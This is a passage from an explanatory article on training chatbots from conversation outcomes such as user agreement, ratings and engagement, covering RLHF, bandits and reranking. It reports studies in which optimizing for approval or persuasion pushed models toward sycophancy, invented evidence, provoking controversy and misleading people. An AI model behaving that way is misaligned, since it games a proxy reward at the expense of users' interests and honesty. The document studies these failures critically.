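# Reinforcing a chatbot from how its conversations turn out: user agreement as a reward, and where it departs from the user's interests

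## What does it mean to reinforce a chatbot from how a conversation turns out?

Developers can train a chatbot on its own conversations by recording how each one turned out, then adjusting the system to make replies from the conversations that went well more likely. A good outcome might be a solved problem, a sale, a return visit or the user's agreement. Agreement is the easiest to collect because people express it in ordinary conversation.

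Suppose a user has argued with her sister and asks a chatbot whether to call her today or wait. The chatbot advises waiting until the weekend, and the user replies, "yes, you're right". The developer's software logs the advice as a success, and from then on the chatbot is slightly more likely to advise waiting when someone describes a similar argument.

Three terms from reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error, describe what happened. The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible reply its probability in a given conversation. In most current chatbots the policy is the language model itself; in narrower systems it is a dialogue manager, a component that picks the next move from a fixed menu. Suppose the policy gave "ring today" a probability of 0.45, "wait" 0.30, and everything else 0.25. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase, here 1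 for "yes, you're right" and 0 for any other answer. The *update* is the resulting change in the policy. It might raise the probability of "wait" from 0.30 to 0.33, which would lower the combined probability of the other replies by 0.03, since all the probabilities must add up to one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the general loop (observe a state, choose an action, receive a reward, update the policy) with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. The thermostat's reward depends on the temperature, which is what its owner cares about, whereas the chatbot's reward depends on a remark the user made before anyone knew how her sister would react to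 the silence.

A *proxy reward* stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Here that is the user's interests, meaning what benefits her, judged with knowledge of the relevant facts and counting later effects. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adds human approval as a layer between the proxy and what it stands in for. People under time pressure approve of something slightly different from what developers want, and the system usually trains on an approximation of that approval.

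### What the developer can record

User agreement, in the broad sense, is any sign in the conversation that the user assents to, accepts or approves of what the system said. Some signs are explicit feedback, meaning deliberate ratings. The rest are implicit feedback, which the developer infers from behaviour. Some of these behaviours, such as leaving, are at best indirect evidence of agreement, but developers use them as rewards in the same way. From the most deliberate to the least, the usual signals are these:

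- A rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, records that the user stopped to press a button on one particular message. Few people do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with Meta's AI chatbot, where about 0.1% of the system's messages drew a heart.
- Verbal assent ("yes", "thanks", "great job") records approval in the user's own words. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, marked up the user turns in 109 logged conversations and found praise rare and complaints frequent, especially later on. They also noticed that users tend to praise a model for not refusing an improper request.
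- Acceptance of a suggestion records a decision or a changed opinion. Researchers can get at this by asking twice. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults rate their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model.
- Sentiment records the tone of the user's next message. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used logs from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, with 3.1 million user messages. In one version they counted a bot turn as good if the next message ran to at least five words and a classifier found its tone positive.
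- Length records effort. Another of their versions counted a turn as good if the user's next message had 20 words or more. Pang and colleagues concede that a long message can also be a tirade.
- Rephrasing, or correcting the system, records that the last reply missed. It doesn't say whether the reply was wrong or merely wrong for this person. Someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan: that example comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a model sort such feedback from real conversations, and it judged that about 48% of cases would apply to everybody asking the same question.
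- Leaving records only that no further message came. Pang and colleagues scored a bot turn 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if not, which puts a bored user and a satisfied one in the same column.
- Returning another day records that the user came back, without the reason. Han and colleagues counted a user as retained if he or she was active between days 8 and 14 after the first day of use. They warn that signals this remote from any single reply can be much harder to model.

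Deliberate signals are scarcer than the others but easier to interpret, so developers tend to look for one that tracks a remote signal, such as retention. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. These are correlations, adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, and retention is only a sign that people kept using the product.

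Feedback that users put into words has its own weakness, because software has to find it first. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to identify feedback turn by turn in whole conversations, it found 36% of what human annotators had marked, and only 61% of what it flagged was feedback. A reward based on users saying "yes, you're right" therefore often depends on a classifier's guess that they said something like that.

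### Echoing the user and winning the user over

The story of the quarrel left out what the user thought before she asked. The chatbot confirmed her opinion if she was already inclined to wait, and changed her mind if she had meant to ring, but the log and the reward are the same either way.

Neither echoing users nor persuading them is bad in itself. A chatbot should tell users when they are right, and a good argument may help them when they are wrong. But each approach has a low-effort version. For echoing, it is sycophancy, which means affirming or flattering the user where accuracy or good judgement calls for something else. This takes little skill, since people often reveal the answer they hope for in how they phrase the question. Wen and colleagues list sycophantic, assertive and verbose replies among the flawed answers that human raters are known to approve.

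Researchers have also trained directly for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a model to predict, at each point in a political conversation, how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies per turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. With open-source models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

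Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, took the human listener out and trained the persuader's own weights. A language model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, another played the juror, and the reward was in essence

$$\mu_T - \mu_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the probability of conviction that the juror reports at the start and $\mu_T$ the probability after the last of $T$ rounds (three, in these trials). Against a juror who began at 0.1, the smaller of their two main models moved that probability by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 after it. Over the same training the number of invented pieces of evidence went from about one per trial to more than six.

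Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 transcripts to see which tactics were associated with a larger shift, after allowing for the strength of each case. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror to change belief and false information ranked near the top, but logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. The formula rewarded all of these tactics without requiring invention, so training could reinforce whichever was easiest to find. How far this applies to people is less certain. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told a model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell and its human listeners were no more persuaded, which suggests that the falsehoods in their study were a by-product of making more claims.

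### The full-scale procedure in outline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is similar to these schemes but larger in scale, and most well-known chatbots have gone through some form of it. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions in a conversational format. Annotators, usually paid, compare replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a *reward model* on these choices, typically a second language model that outputs a single score instead of text. Finally, they train the first model, called the policy, to produce replies that score well. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage.

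The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two replies $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. On the right, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for a reply, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the annotator prefers each reply 50% of the time. If one reply scores a point higher, the annotator prefers it about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%.

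Fitting the model amounts to choosing its parameters so that the annotators' actual choices come out as probable as possible. For each comparison the procedure minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the reply that the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one that he or she rejected. A lead of one point for the chosen reply costs 0.31, and a lead of one point for the rejected reply costs 1.31, so errors pull harder on the parameters.

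The last stage looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score over prompts $x$ from a training set $D$ and replies $y$ that the policy produces. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is also averaged over the prompts here. It is zero when the trained policy gives every reply the same probability as the starting model does, and it grows as those probabilities move further apart. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalized. Developers include this *KL penalty* because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy trained only to maximize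 its score may find replies that score well but help nobody.

What the penalty does is easiest to see in the exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives (with another letter for $\beta$) as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows with the score, then rescales the results to add up to one, as the sign $\propto$ indicates. In the quarrel example, "wait" began at 0.30 and "ring today" at 0.45. If "wait" scores one point higher, the odds of "wait" over "ring today" rise from 2 to 3 to about 1.8 to 1 with $\beta = 1$, and to nearly 15,000 to 1 with $\beta = 0.1$. A reply that the starting model would never give stays at zero whatever its score.

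In the standard form of RLHF, each episode is one prompt and one reply. The prompts come from a fixed set, so the model's reply doesn't affect the next prompt. In a real conversation, the user's next message depends on the reply, and the outcome may depend on several replies together. Standard RLHF also has an annotator judge the advice, while someone else bears its consequences.

### What "lightweight" means

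Full-scale training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network that determine its output. A scheme is lightweight, or works "without full-scale training", when feedback changes something much smaller. Four things are commonly changed instead, and the user's "yes" affects each one differently.

| What changes | What the "yes" does | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
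| A table of choices | Adds a success to the entry for "advise waiting" after a family quarrel | Whatever puts the advice into words |
| A ranking step | Becomes a training example for the model that scores candidate replies | The model that writes the candidates |
| Stored text | Saves the exchange, which software adds to the prompt when a similar question comes in | All the weights |
| A small share of the weights | Shifts a small set of parameters, often ones that the developer added for the purpose | The bulk of the network |

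The size of the update is a separate choice from the source of the signal. Pang and colleagues used signals from ordinary users and made a small change. BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate replies and a classifier picked one, while the chatbot's own weights stayed fixed. Han and colleagues also used signals from ordinary users, but trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 256 high-end processors for one to two days. InstructGPT combined paid annotators with full training. Hackenburg and colleagues used paid participants and, in the experiment with 12 candidates, a ranking step. Whether users' hearts are a good reward and whether small updates work are therefore separate questions that need separate evidence.

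"Lightweight" describes only what happens to the policy, and the rest of the system can take a lot of data and computation. The scorer in Hackenburg and colleagues' study was a version of GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, that they had trained on 56,283 conversations, and the chatbot discarded at least eleven drafts for every message it sent. A lightweight method can also be effective. The ranking step increased the opinion shift from an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 percentage points to about 9, as much as GPT-4o achieved without it.

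## How can a system learn which dialogue path to take by counting outcomes?

In the smallest schemes, the developer writes every move in advance, and the system learns only when to use each one, by tallying how conversations went after each choice. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, so it is easy to follow what happens when the system counts the user's agreement.

### A conversation as a table

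Singh, Litman and colleagues built NJFun, an experimental telephone service that told callers about things to do in New Jersey, and described it in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2002). The service needed an activity, a place and a time of day from each caller. Speech recognition was unreliable, so the designers repeatedly had to decide whether the system should ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one, and whether it should check what the recogniser returned or move on.

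They described each point in a call by seven features, such as which fact the system was asking for, how confident the recogniser was and how many times the system had already asked. Only 62 combinations, or states, could occur. In 42 of them the dialogue manager had two moves to choose from, and in the rest the designers fixed the move. A policy is a list of 42 two-way choices, so there are $2^{42}$ possible policies, about 4.4 trillion. That is too many to try, but filling in the table requires evidence on only 84 pairs of state and move.

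To get that evidence, Singh and colleagues first let the system choose at random. For each state $s$ and move $a$, they counted how often each next state $s'$ followed, which gave an estimated probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The value of a move is then

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward for the move. The sum is the average value of the next state, assuming the system makes the best available move from there. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for a success three steps later is multiplied by $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. The procedure starts with every value at zero and applies the equation to the whole table repeatedly until the values settle. Each pass spreads the effect of a reward at the end of the call one step further back.

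In an invented example, the recogniser has returned "Lambertville" with low confidence. In ten past calls, asking the caller to confirm led eight times to a state worth 0.6 and twice to one worth 0.1. With $\gamma = 1$ and no immediate reward, confirming is worth $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.50$. Moving on without confirming led five times to a state worth 0.6 and five times to one worth −0.4, so it is worth 0.10, and the system learns to confirm. A lower $\gamma$ would count against confirming, because the extra question delays the final reward. In NJFun, reasonable values of $\gamma$ all led to the same policy, so Singh and colleagues left it at 1.

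Their reward was task success. Each caller had an assignment, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. The system earned +1 if it searched its database with exactly the right three facts and −1 otherwise. After 54 AT&T employees made 311 training calls, 21 others made 124 calls to a version that used the learned policy. This version opened with the broad question, narrowed its questions when it had to repeat them, and mostly asked for confirmation when the recogniser's confidence was low. The task completion rate rose from 52% to 64%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The improvement was significant on a more lenient measure that gave partial credit (p = 0.029).

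Callers also rated each call "good", "so-so" or "bad" and filled in a short survey, and none of these ratings changed significantly. The average call rating went from 0.18 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 21 test callers, the study could easily have missed a modest change in either direction. Still, the system got considerably better at finding what callers were looking for without a visible rise in their approval. If Singh and colleagues had rewarded "good" ratings instead, they would have used the same equation to find moves that earn those ratings, and might have settled on a different policy.

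The change also differed between callers' earlier and later tasks, which the average doesn't show. On the last four of the six tasks, completion rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two it fell from 66% to 55%, though that drop could be chance. Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy suited people who already had some practice with the system.

### Choosing one reply at a time

The table becomes much smaller if the reward comes straight after the reply and the system ignores where the conversation goes next, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. What remains is a *bandit*, a learner that chooses repeatedly among options and sees the reward only of the option it chose. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) For each reply $a$ it can keep a running average of the reward,

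$$Q_a \leftarrow Q_a + \frac{1}{N_a}\,(r - Q_a),$$

where $N_a$ counts the uses of that reply, including the latest, and $r$ is the latest reward. A reply that averaged 0.50 over four uses and then earns a 1 moves up to 0.60.

Always sending the reply with the highest average is risky. If the first person to receive a good reply happens to object, its average is zero and it may never get another chance. The simplest fix is *epsilon-greedy* choice. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ the system picks among all $K$ replies at random, and otherwise it takes the current best:

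$$\pi(a) = \begin{cases} 1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest average},\\ \varepsilon/K & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This explores at the same rate forever, even after the evidence is overwhelming. *Thompson sampling* explores less as the evidence accumulates. For rewards of 0 or 1, the standard version, which *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) sets out in an appendix, represents the uncertainty about each reply's success rate with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. With $S_a$ successes and $F_a$ failures so far, and no initial preference, the system draws

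$$\theta_a \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1 + S_a,\; 1 + F_a)$$

for every reply and sends the one with the highest draw. A reply with few trials has a wide curve and sometimes draws a high number, so it gets tested. As the counts grow, the curves narrow and the better reply wins nearly every draw.

### Two replies, one of which agrees

Suppose users describe a plan that may have a flaw, and the developer has written two replies, one that agrees and one that corrects. Users agree with the first reply 80% of the time, and it serves their interests 40% of the time. They agree with the correcting reply only 60% of the time, but it serves their interests 70% of the time. The bandit receives a reward of 1 when the user agrees and 0 otherwise, and the log doesn't record whether the reply helped.

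The table shows four conversations under Thompson sampling. The last three columns give the chance that the next reply will be the agreeing one, and the expected rates of assent and benefit given that chance.

| What happened | Agreeing reply | Correcting reply | Chance of agreeing next | Expected assent | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 70% | 55% |
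| System agreed, user assented | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 67% | 73% | 50% |
| System corrected, user objected | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 83% | 77% | 45% |
| System agreed, user assented | Beta(3, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 90% | 78% | 43% |
| System corrected, user assented | Beta(3, 1) | Beta(2, 2) | 80% | 76% | 46% |

Four conversations prove very little, and different luck could have tilted the early numbers towards correcting. After about fifty uses of each reply, the 20-point gap in assent is a little over twice its standard error. Beyond that the direction is settled, and the system ends up sending the agreeing reply almost every time. Assent rises from 70% to 80%, while benefit falls from 55% to 40%. Epsilon-greedy choice with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would keep correcting 5% of users and settle at 79% assent and 41.5% benefit.

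The algorithm worked as designed. If the log had recorded benefit instead of assent, the same updates would have led to the correcting reply, which had 60% assent and 70% benefit. Rewarding assent would also have helped users if assent and benefit had ranked the replies in the same order. The damage is limited because the system can only choose from a small menu, and the developer wrote nothing worse than the agreeing reply.

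### Bandits with a language model attached

Recent systems use a bandit to pick a strategy and a language model to write the words. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this for four weeks with 54 people, mostly university students, who received a daily message encouraging them to exercise. The bandit chose among four strategies: tracking one's activity, stressing the benefits of exercise, stressing the downsides of inactivity, and comparing oneself with others. Its only reward was the user's rating of how helpful the message was, from 1 to 5.

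Fixed messages averaged 2.62 when the system picked the strategy at random and 2.76 when the bandit picked it. Messages that a language model wrote averaged 3.79 whether the model or the bandit chose the strategy. Hofer and colleagues conclude from interviews that people mainly wanted a reply to what they had just written, which no choice among the four strategies could provide.

The bandit also had little to work with. Each of the two versions learned from fewer than 200 ratings. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, who describe the algorithm used in the same trial, give the expected rating of strategy $a$ as

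$$\mu_{a,t} = X_t^{\top}\beta + D(a)^{\top}\gamma,$$

where $X_t$ describes the user that day, $D(a)$ marks the strategy, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights to learn (this $\gamma$ has nothing to do with discounting). The user's term is identical for all four strategies, so it drops out when the system compares them. As written, the formula can find the strategy that people like best on average, but it can't match strategies to people.

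It is harder to tell whether the messages helped anyone. The trial measured approval daily but hardly measured benefit. Song and colleagues report that only some participants completed the motivation survey both before and after, and that the changes were small and noisy.

A bandit can do better when its reward is closer to the goal. In *No One Size Fits All*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) used a bandit to choose among five ways of rewriting a question before GPT-4o answered it. The reward came mostly from a model that compared the answer with a reference answer. Average accuracy over 16 test settings rose from 68.1% without rewriting to 76.6%. This reward requires reference answers, which don't exist for a conversation about a quarrel with one's sister.

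There is still little evidence from real users. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2025) describes a bandit that picks which of several language models should reply at each step, using the user's yes-or-no satisfaction as the reward. By design, it ignores how a reply affects later steps. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) tests a related way of choosing among models, but its dataset contained no conversational feedback, so the experimenters generated it artificially.

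### Alexa and the users who tried again

Counting has worked at a much larger scale where the system's mistakes are easy to notice. When Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, fails to find "maj and dragons", some people give up and others repeat themselves until the band Imagine Dragons starts playing. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues used three months of such attempts by millions of customers to rewrite failing requests before the rest of the system processed them (*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, 2019).

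They grouped requests into sessions with gaps of at most 45 seconds and converted each request into a structured interpretation, such as "play music, album: Despicable Me". These interpretations are the states. Each session ends in failure if the user interrupted with something like "stop", or gave up after Alexa could not carry out the request. Every other session ends in success. For a first request $s$ and a possible replacement $t$, the score is

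$$\Phi(t) = P(\text{success} \mid t)\, \sum_{n \ge 0} P^{(n)}(t \mid s),$$

where $P^{(n)}(t \mid s)$ is the probability of being at $t$ exactly $n$ requests after $s$. The score works out as the share of paths from $s$ that end in success directly after $t$. If some $t$ scores higher than the original request's own chance of immediate success, the best-scoring $t$ becomes the rewrite. Every probability is a ratio of counts, and the finished product is a lookup table that Alexa's software refreshes daily.

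In a live comparison lasting over two weeks, the rewrites reduced the rate of defective interactions by more than 30%. Three months after launch, rewrites that significantly improved results outnumbered those that worsened them by 11.8 to 1. But "success" here means only that nobody complained or gave up. The system learned to turn a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" into "Carter Four", probably because the first had often failed and people had settled for the second, which the system then counted as what they had wanted. Ponnusamy and colleagues relied on a blocklist to remove such cases, and added to it any rewrites that did worse than the unchanged request.

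### Which turn earned the "yes"?

Alexa's rewriting and NJFun's table both require *credit assignment*, deciding which earlier moves a later outcome should strengthen or weaken. Suppose a chatbot asks a user what happened with her sister, sympathises, and advises waiting. She replies, "yes, you're right". Crediting only the last move ignores the possibility that the sympathy won her over. Crediting all three, perhaps with less credit for the earlier ones, rewards the question even if it made no difference.

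Averaging over many conversations can separate useful moves from useless ones, because a useless move turns up as often before a "no" as before a "yes". But this requires the same situation to recur with different moves in it. NJFun had only 62 states and calls of at most a dozen or so exchanges, yet eight states came up fewer than ten times in training. In open conversation, hardly any exchange repeats exactly, so the developer has to group situations by a few features. The system then wrongly attributes the effects of anything those features leave out to its own moves. If the user already held an opinion, for example, whichever move came before her "yes" gets the credit.

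*Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of this problem in Alexa, which arose once the system's own rewrites began to appear in its logs. When people say "play theme", the system silently changes it to "play team by lorde" and the right song plays, but the log credits the success to "play theme". After enough of these successes, the request no longer seems to need fixing, so the system drops the rewrite, the errors return, and the cycle starts over. Always crediting the rewrite causes the opposite problem. When a bad rewrite turns "play la da dee" into "play lady", the failure counts against a request that was fine.

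Their solution compares how often a request succeeds with the rewrite and without it. Each success rate has its own Beta distribution, and the probability that one exceeds the other determines how much weight the rewrite receives. The table of four conversations above uses the same calculation for the chance of agreeing next. The comparison requires a log that records both what the system did and what the user said, and enough cases with and without the rewrite.

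### Learning from old logs

Developers often have a large log from an old policy and would like to know how a new one would have done without trying it on users. The difficulty is that the log shows only how people responded to the replies they received. The *inverse-propensity estimate* corrects for this by reweighting:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\; r_i.$$

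In conversation $i$, $x_i$ is the situation, $a_i$ the reply and $r_i$ the reward. The numerator is the probability that the new policy $\pi$ would choose that reply, and the denominator, called the propensity, is the probability that the old policy $\pi_0$ chose it. A reply that the new policy would use twice as often counts double. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) use the same weighting to choose prompts for a language model whose parameters stay fixed. They note that the method is unbiased only if the old policy had some chance of choosing everything the new one might choose.

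Suppose that, of the two replies, the old policy chose the agreeing one 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 logged conversations, about 50 contain the correcting reply. To estimate how a policy that always corrects would do, we give each of those 50 a weight of $1/0.05 = 20$ and the other 950 a weight of zero. On average the estimate equals the true assent rate of 60%, but a single user who says yes instead of no shifts it by two percentage points, and its standard error is about 11 points. If all 1,000 conversations had contained the correcting reply, the standard error would have been about 1.5 points.

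If the old policy corrected only one user in a thousand, the log would hold about one such conversation, with a weight of 1,000. The estimate would be 100% if that user assented and 0% if not. If the old policy never corrected anyone, the formula returns zero, regardless of how users would have responded. A system that has converged on agreeing therefore stops producing data on how users respond to anything else. Even a precise estimate would only predict assent, since that is the outcome recorded in the log.

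Whole dialogue paths are even harder to evaluate, because the weights multiply. In NJFun's random training calls, a call with $k$ two-way choices had a probability of $2^{-k}$ of matching a given policy at every choice, so a matching call with ten choices would have a weight of 1,024. Singh and colleagues compared policies by averaging the matching calls without weights, which gives short calls too much influence. Each policy matched between 5 and 15 of the 311 calls. The learned policy matched 12, and callers completed the task in ten of those, or 83%. When the policy was put into service, the completion rate was 64%. The 83% was likely to be an overestimate in any case, because they had selected the policy for doing well on those same 311 calls.

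Developers can reduce the instability by using evidence from similar cases. They can train a model to predict the reward of untried replies, but this introduces new errors where the data are sparse. Kiyohara and colleagues instead pool feedback across prompts that produce similar sentences. This keeps the weights smaller but adds some bias when similar sentences draw different reactions.

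## How can a language model's replies be steered by feedback while its weights stay fixed?

Counting outcomes works when the same choice keeps coming up, but a language model rarely writes the same reply twice. A developer can still steer its replies without changing the weights. Software can choose which of several drafts to send, or it can add text to the prompt, such as a correction from an earlier conversation or a list of past attempts with their scores. Both methods are easy to undo, because removing the added software or text restores the original chatbot.

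### Choosing among drafts

Reranking, or best-of-n selection, means drafting $n$ replies and sending the one that a scoring model rates highest. Pang and colleagues built their scoring model from BlenderBot's logs, which ran from August 2022 to January 2023. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Label the logs. Software looks at what the user wrote after each bot turn and gives the turn a 1 or a 0. Under the "joy and length" label, a turn gets a 1 if an existing emotion classifier finds joy in the user's next message and that message has at least five words.
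2. Train a classifier. A fairly small language model, RoBERTa-large, learns to predict the label from the conversation up to and including the bot's turn. It can't use the user's answer, because in live use there isn't one yet.
3. Select. BlenderBot, which has about 3 billion parameters, drafts 20 replies to each new message, and the software sends the one with the highest predicted probability of a 1.

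If $x$ is the conversation so far and $y_1, \dots, y_{20}$ are the drafts, the user receives

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_{20}\}} P(\text{label} = 1 \mid x, y).$$

In the quarrel example, the drafts might include advice to ring, advice to wait and a question about what the sister said. The classifier gives the highest score to the draft most similar to the replies that users answered cheerfully in the logs, and its labels don't include how any quarrel ended.

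Selection can't produce a reply that the model didn't draft, but 20 drafts can include replies that the model rarely writes. A reply that the model would write once in a hundred tries appears in about 18% of batches of 20, and if it scores highest, the user gets it whenever it appears.

Some labels failed at the second step. Pang and colleagues also tried the number of turns left in the conversation and the total number of words the user would go on to write, but could not train an effective classifier for either. This was probably a credit assignment problem, because the length of a conversation depends on much more than one reply. A classifier for anger or disgust in the user's next message reached only about 55% accuracy.

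### What each signal brought with it

Pang and colleagues showed crowdworkers a reply from the plain chatbot next to one from a reranked version. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The win rate is the percentage of pairs that the reranked version won minus the percentage it lost. The researchers then used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to check the replies for unwelcome properties, and its answers matched theirs more than 90% of the time.

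| Label used for reranking | Win rate (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Next message has 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Tone not negative, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Tone positive, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
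| Joy, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Only the 20-word label and the joy label beat the plain chatbot significantly at the 5% level. As a control, Pang and colleagues also sent whichever of the 20 drafts BlenderBot assigned the highest probability. This scored +3.0, which was not significant, so the labels seem to have added something beyond the benefit of extra drafts.

Rewarding any user reply at all produced the most controversial chatbot. Its controversial replies rose to 24.5%, from 17% for the original, and crowdworkers liked it no better. Pang and colleagues suspect that it was provoking people into answering. Using the joy label, which is closer to user agreement, halved the original's rate to 8.5%. The percentages move in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 replies per version. With that many, the rise is a little under two standard errors and the fall is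 about two and a half, so both changes are somewhat uncertain.

Less controversy isn't always an improvement either. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid talking about injustice or someone's bad day, though they did not test this. Every label also made the chatbot ask more questions, which are an easy way to get an answer, and under three of the labels the share of replies asking for off-topic information rose from 3% to 8%. The crowdworkers judged single replies as onlookers, so a win rate of +9.5 is weak evidence of what the people in the conversations got out of them.

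### Thirty days on a companion app

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, had already tried reranking on its own customers. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They had trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. A smaller model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, scored four drafts of each reply.

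Irvine and colleagues compared three labels for a good reply. The first counted a reply as good if the conversation continued after it, the second if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply, and the third if both were true. They put new users into separate groups, one for each label and one without a scoring model, and followed each group for 30 days.

| Label used for reranking | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
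|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are all relative changes, so +30% would take a retention rate of 10% to 13%. The label that lengthened conversations the most led to the lowest retention of the three, so conversation length was a poor proxy even for the company's commercial goal, let alone for anything users might want from a companion. The margins of error on retention are around 4.5 points each, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

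Star ratings worked less well. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A scoring model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error, while one that predicted whether it would get at least three lengthened them by 9.8%. When nearly all ratings are high, the low ones carry most of the information, and avoiding bad replies helps more than trying to pick the best ones.

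Increasing the number of drafts from four to sixteen lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but drafting takes computing time and users dislike waiting. One added second shortened conversations by 3%. Irvine and colleagues stayed with four drafts. Their paper is an unfinished company preprint, with the letter X in place of some numbers. They measured success by engagement and retention, and did not test whether a month with the app benefited users.

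Both studies date from 2023 and used models that are now far out of date, but the method has lasted. The 2025 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also ranked candidate replies, scoring them by predicted opinion change. Irvine and colleagues described reranking as a first step towards training the chatbot's own weights on the reward, and Pang and colleagues also called reinforcement learning a natural extension. Han and colleagues did this training in 2025, using hearts from Meta's users.

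### Saving corrections for later

Feedback can also reach the model through the prompt. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) attached a growing memory to GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, because retraining the model for every misunderstanding would have cost far too much.

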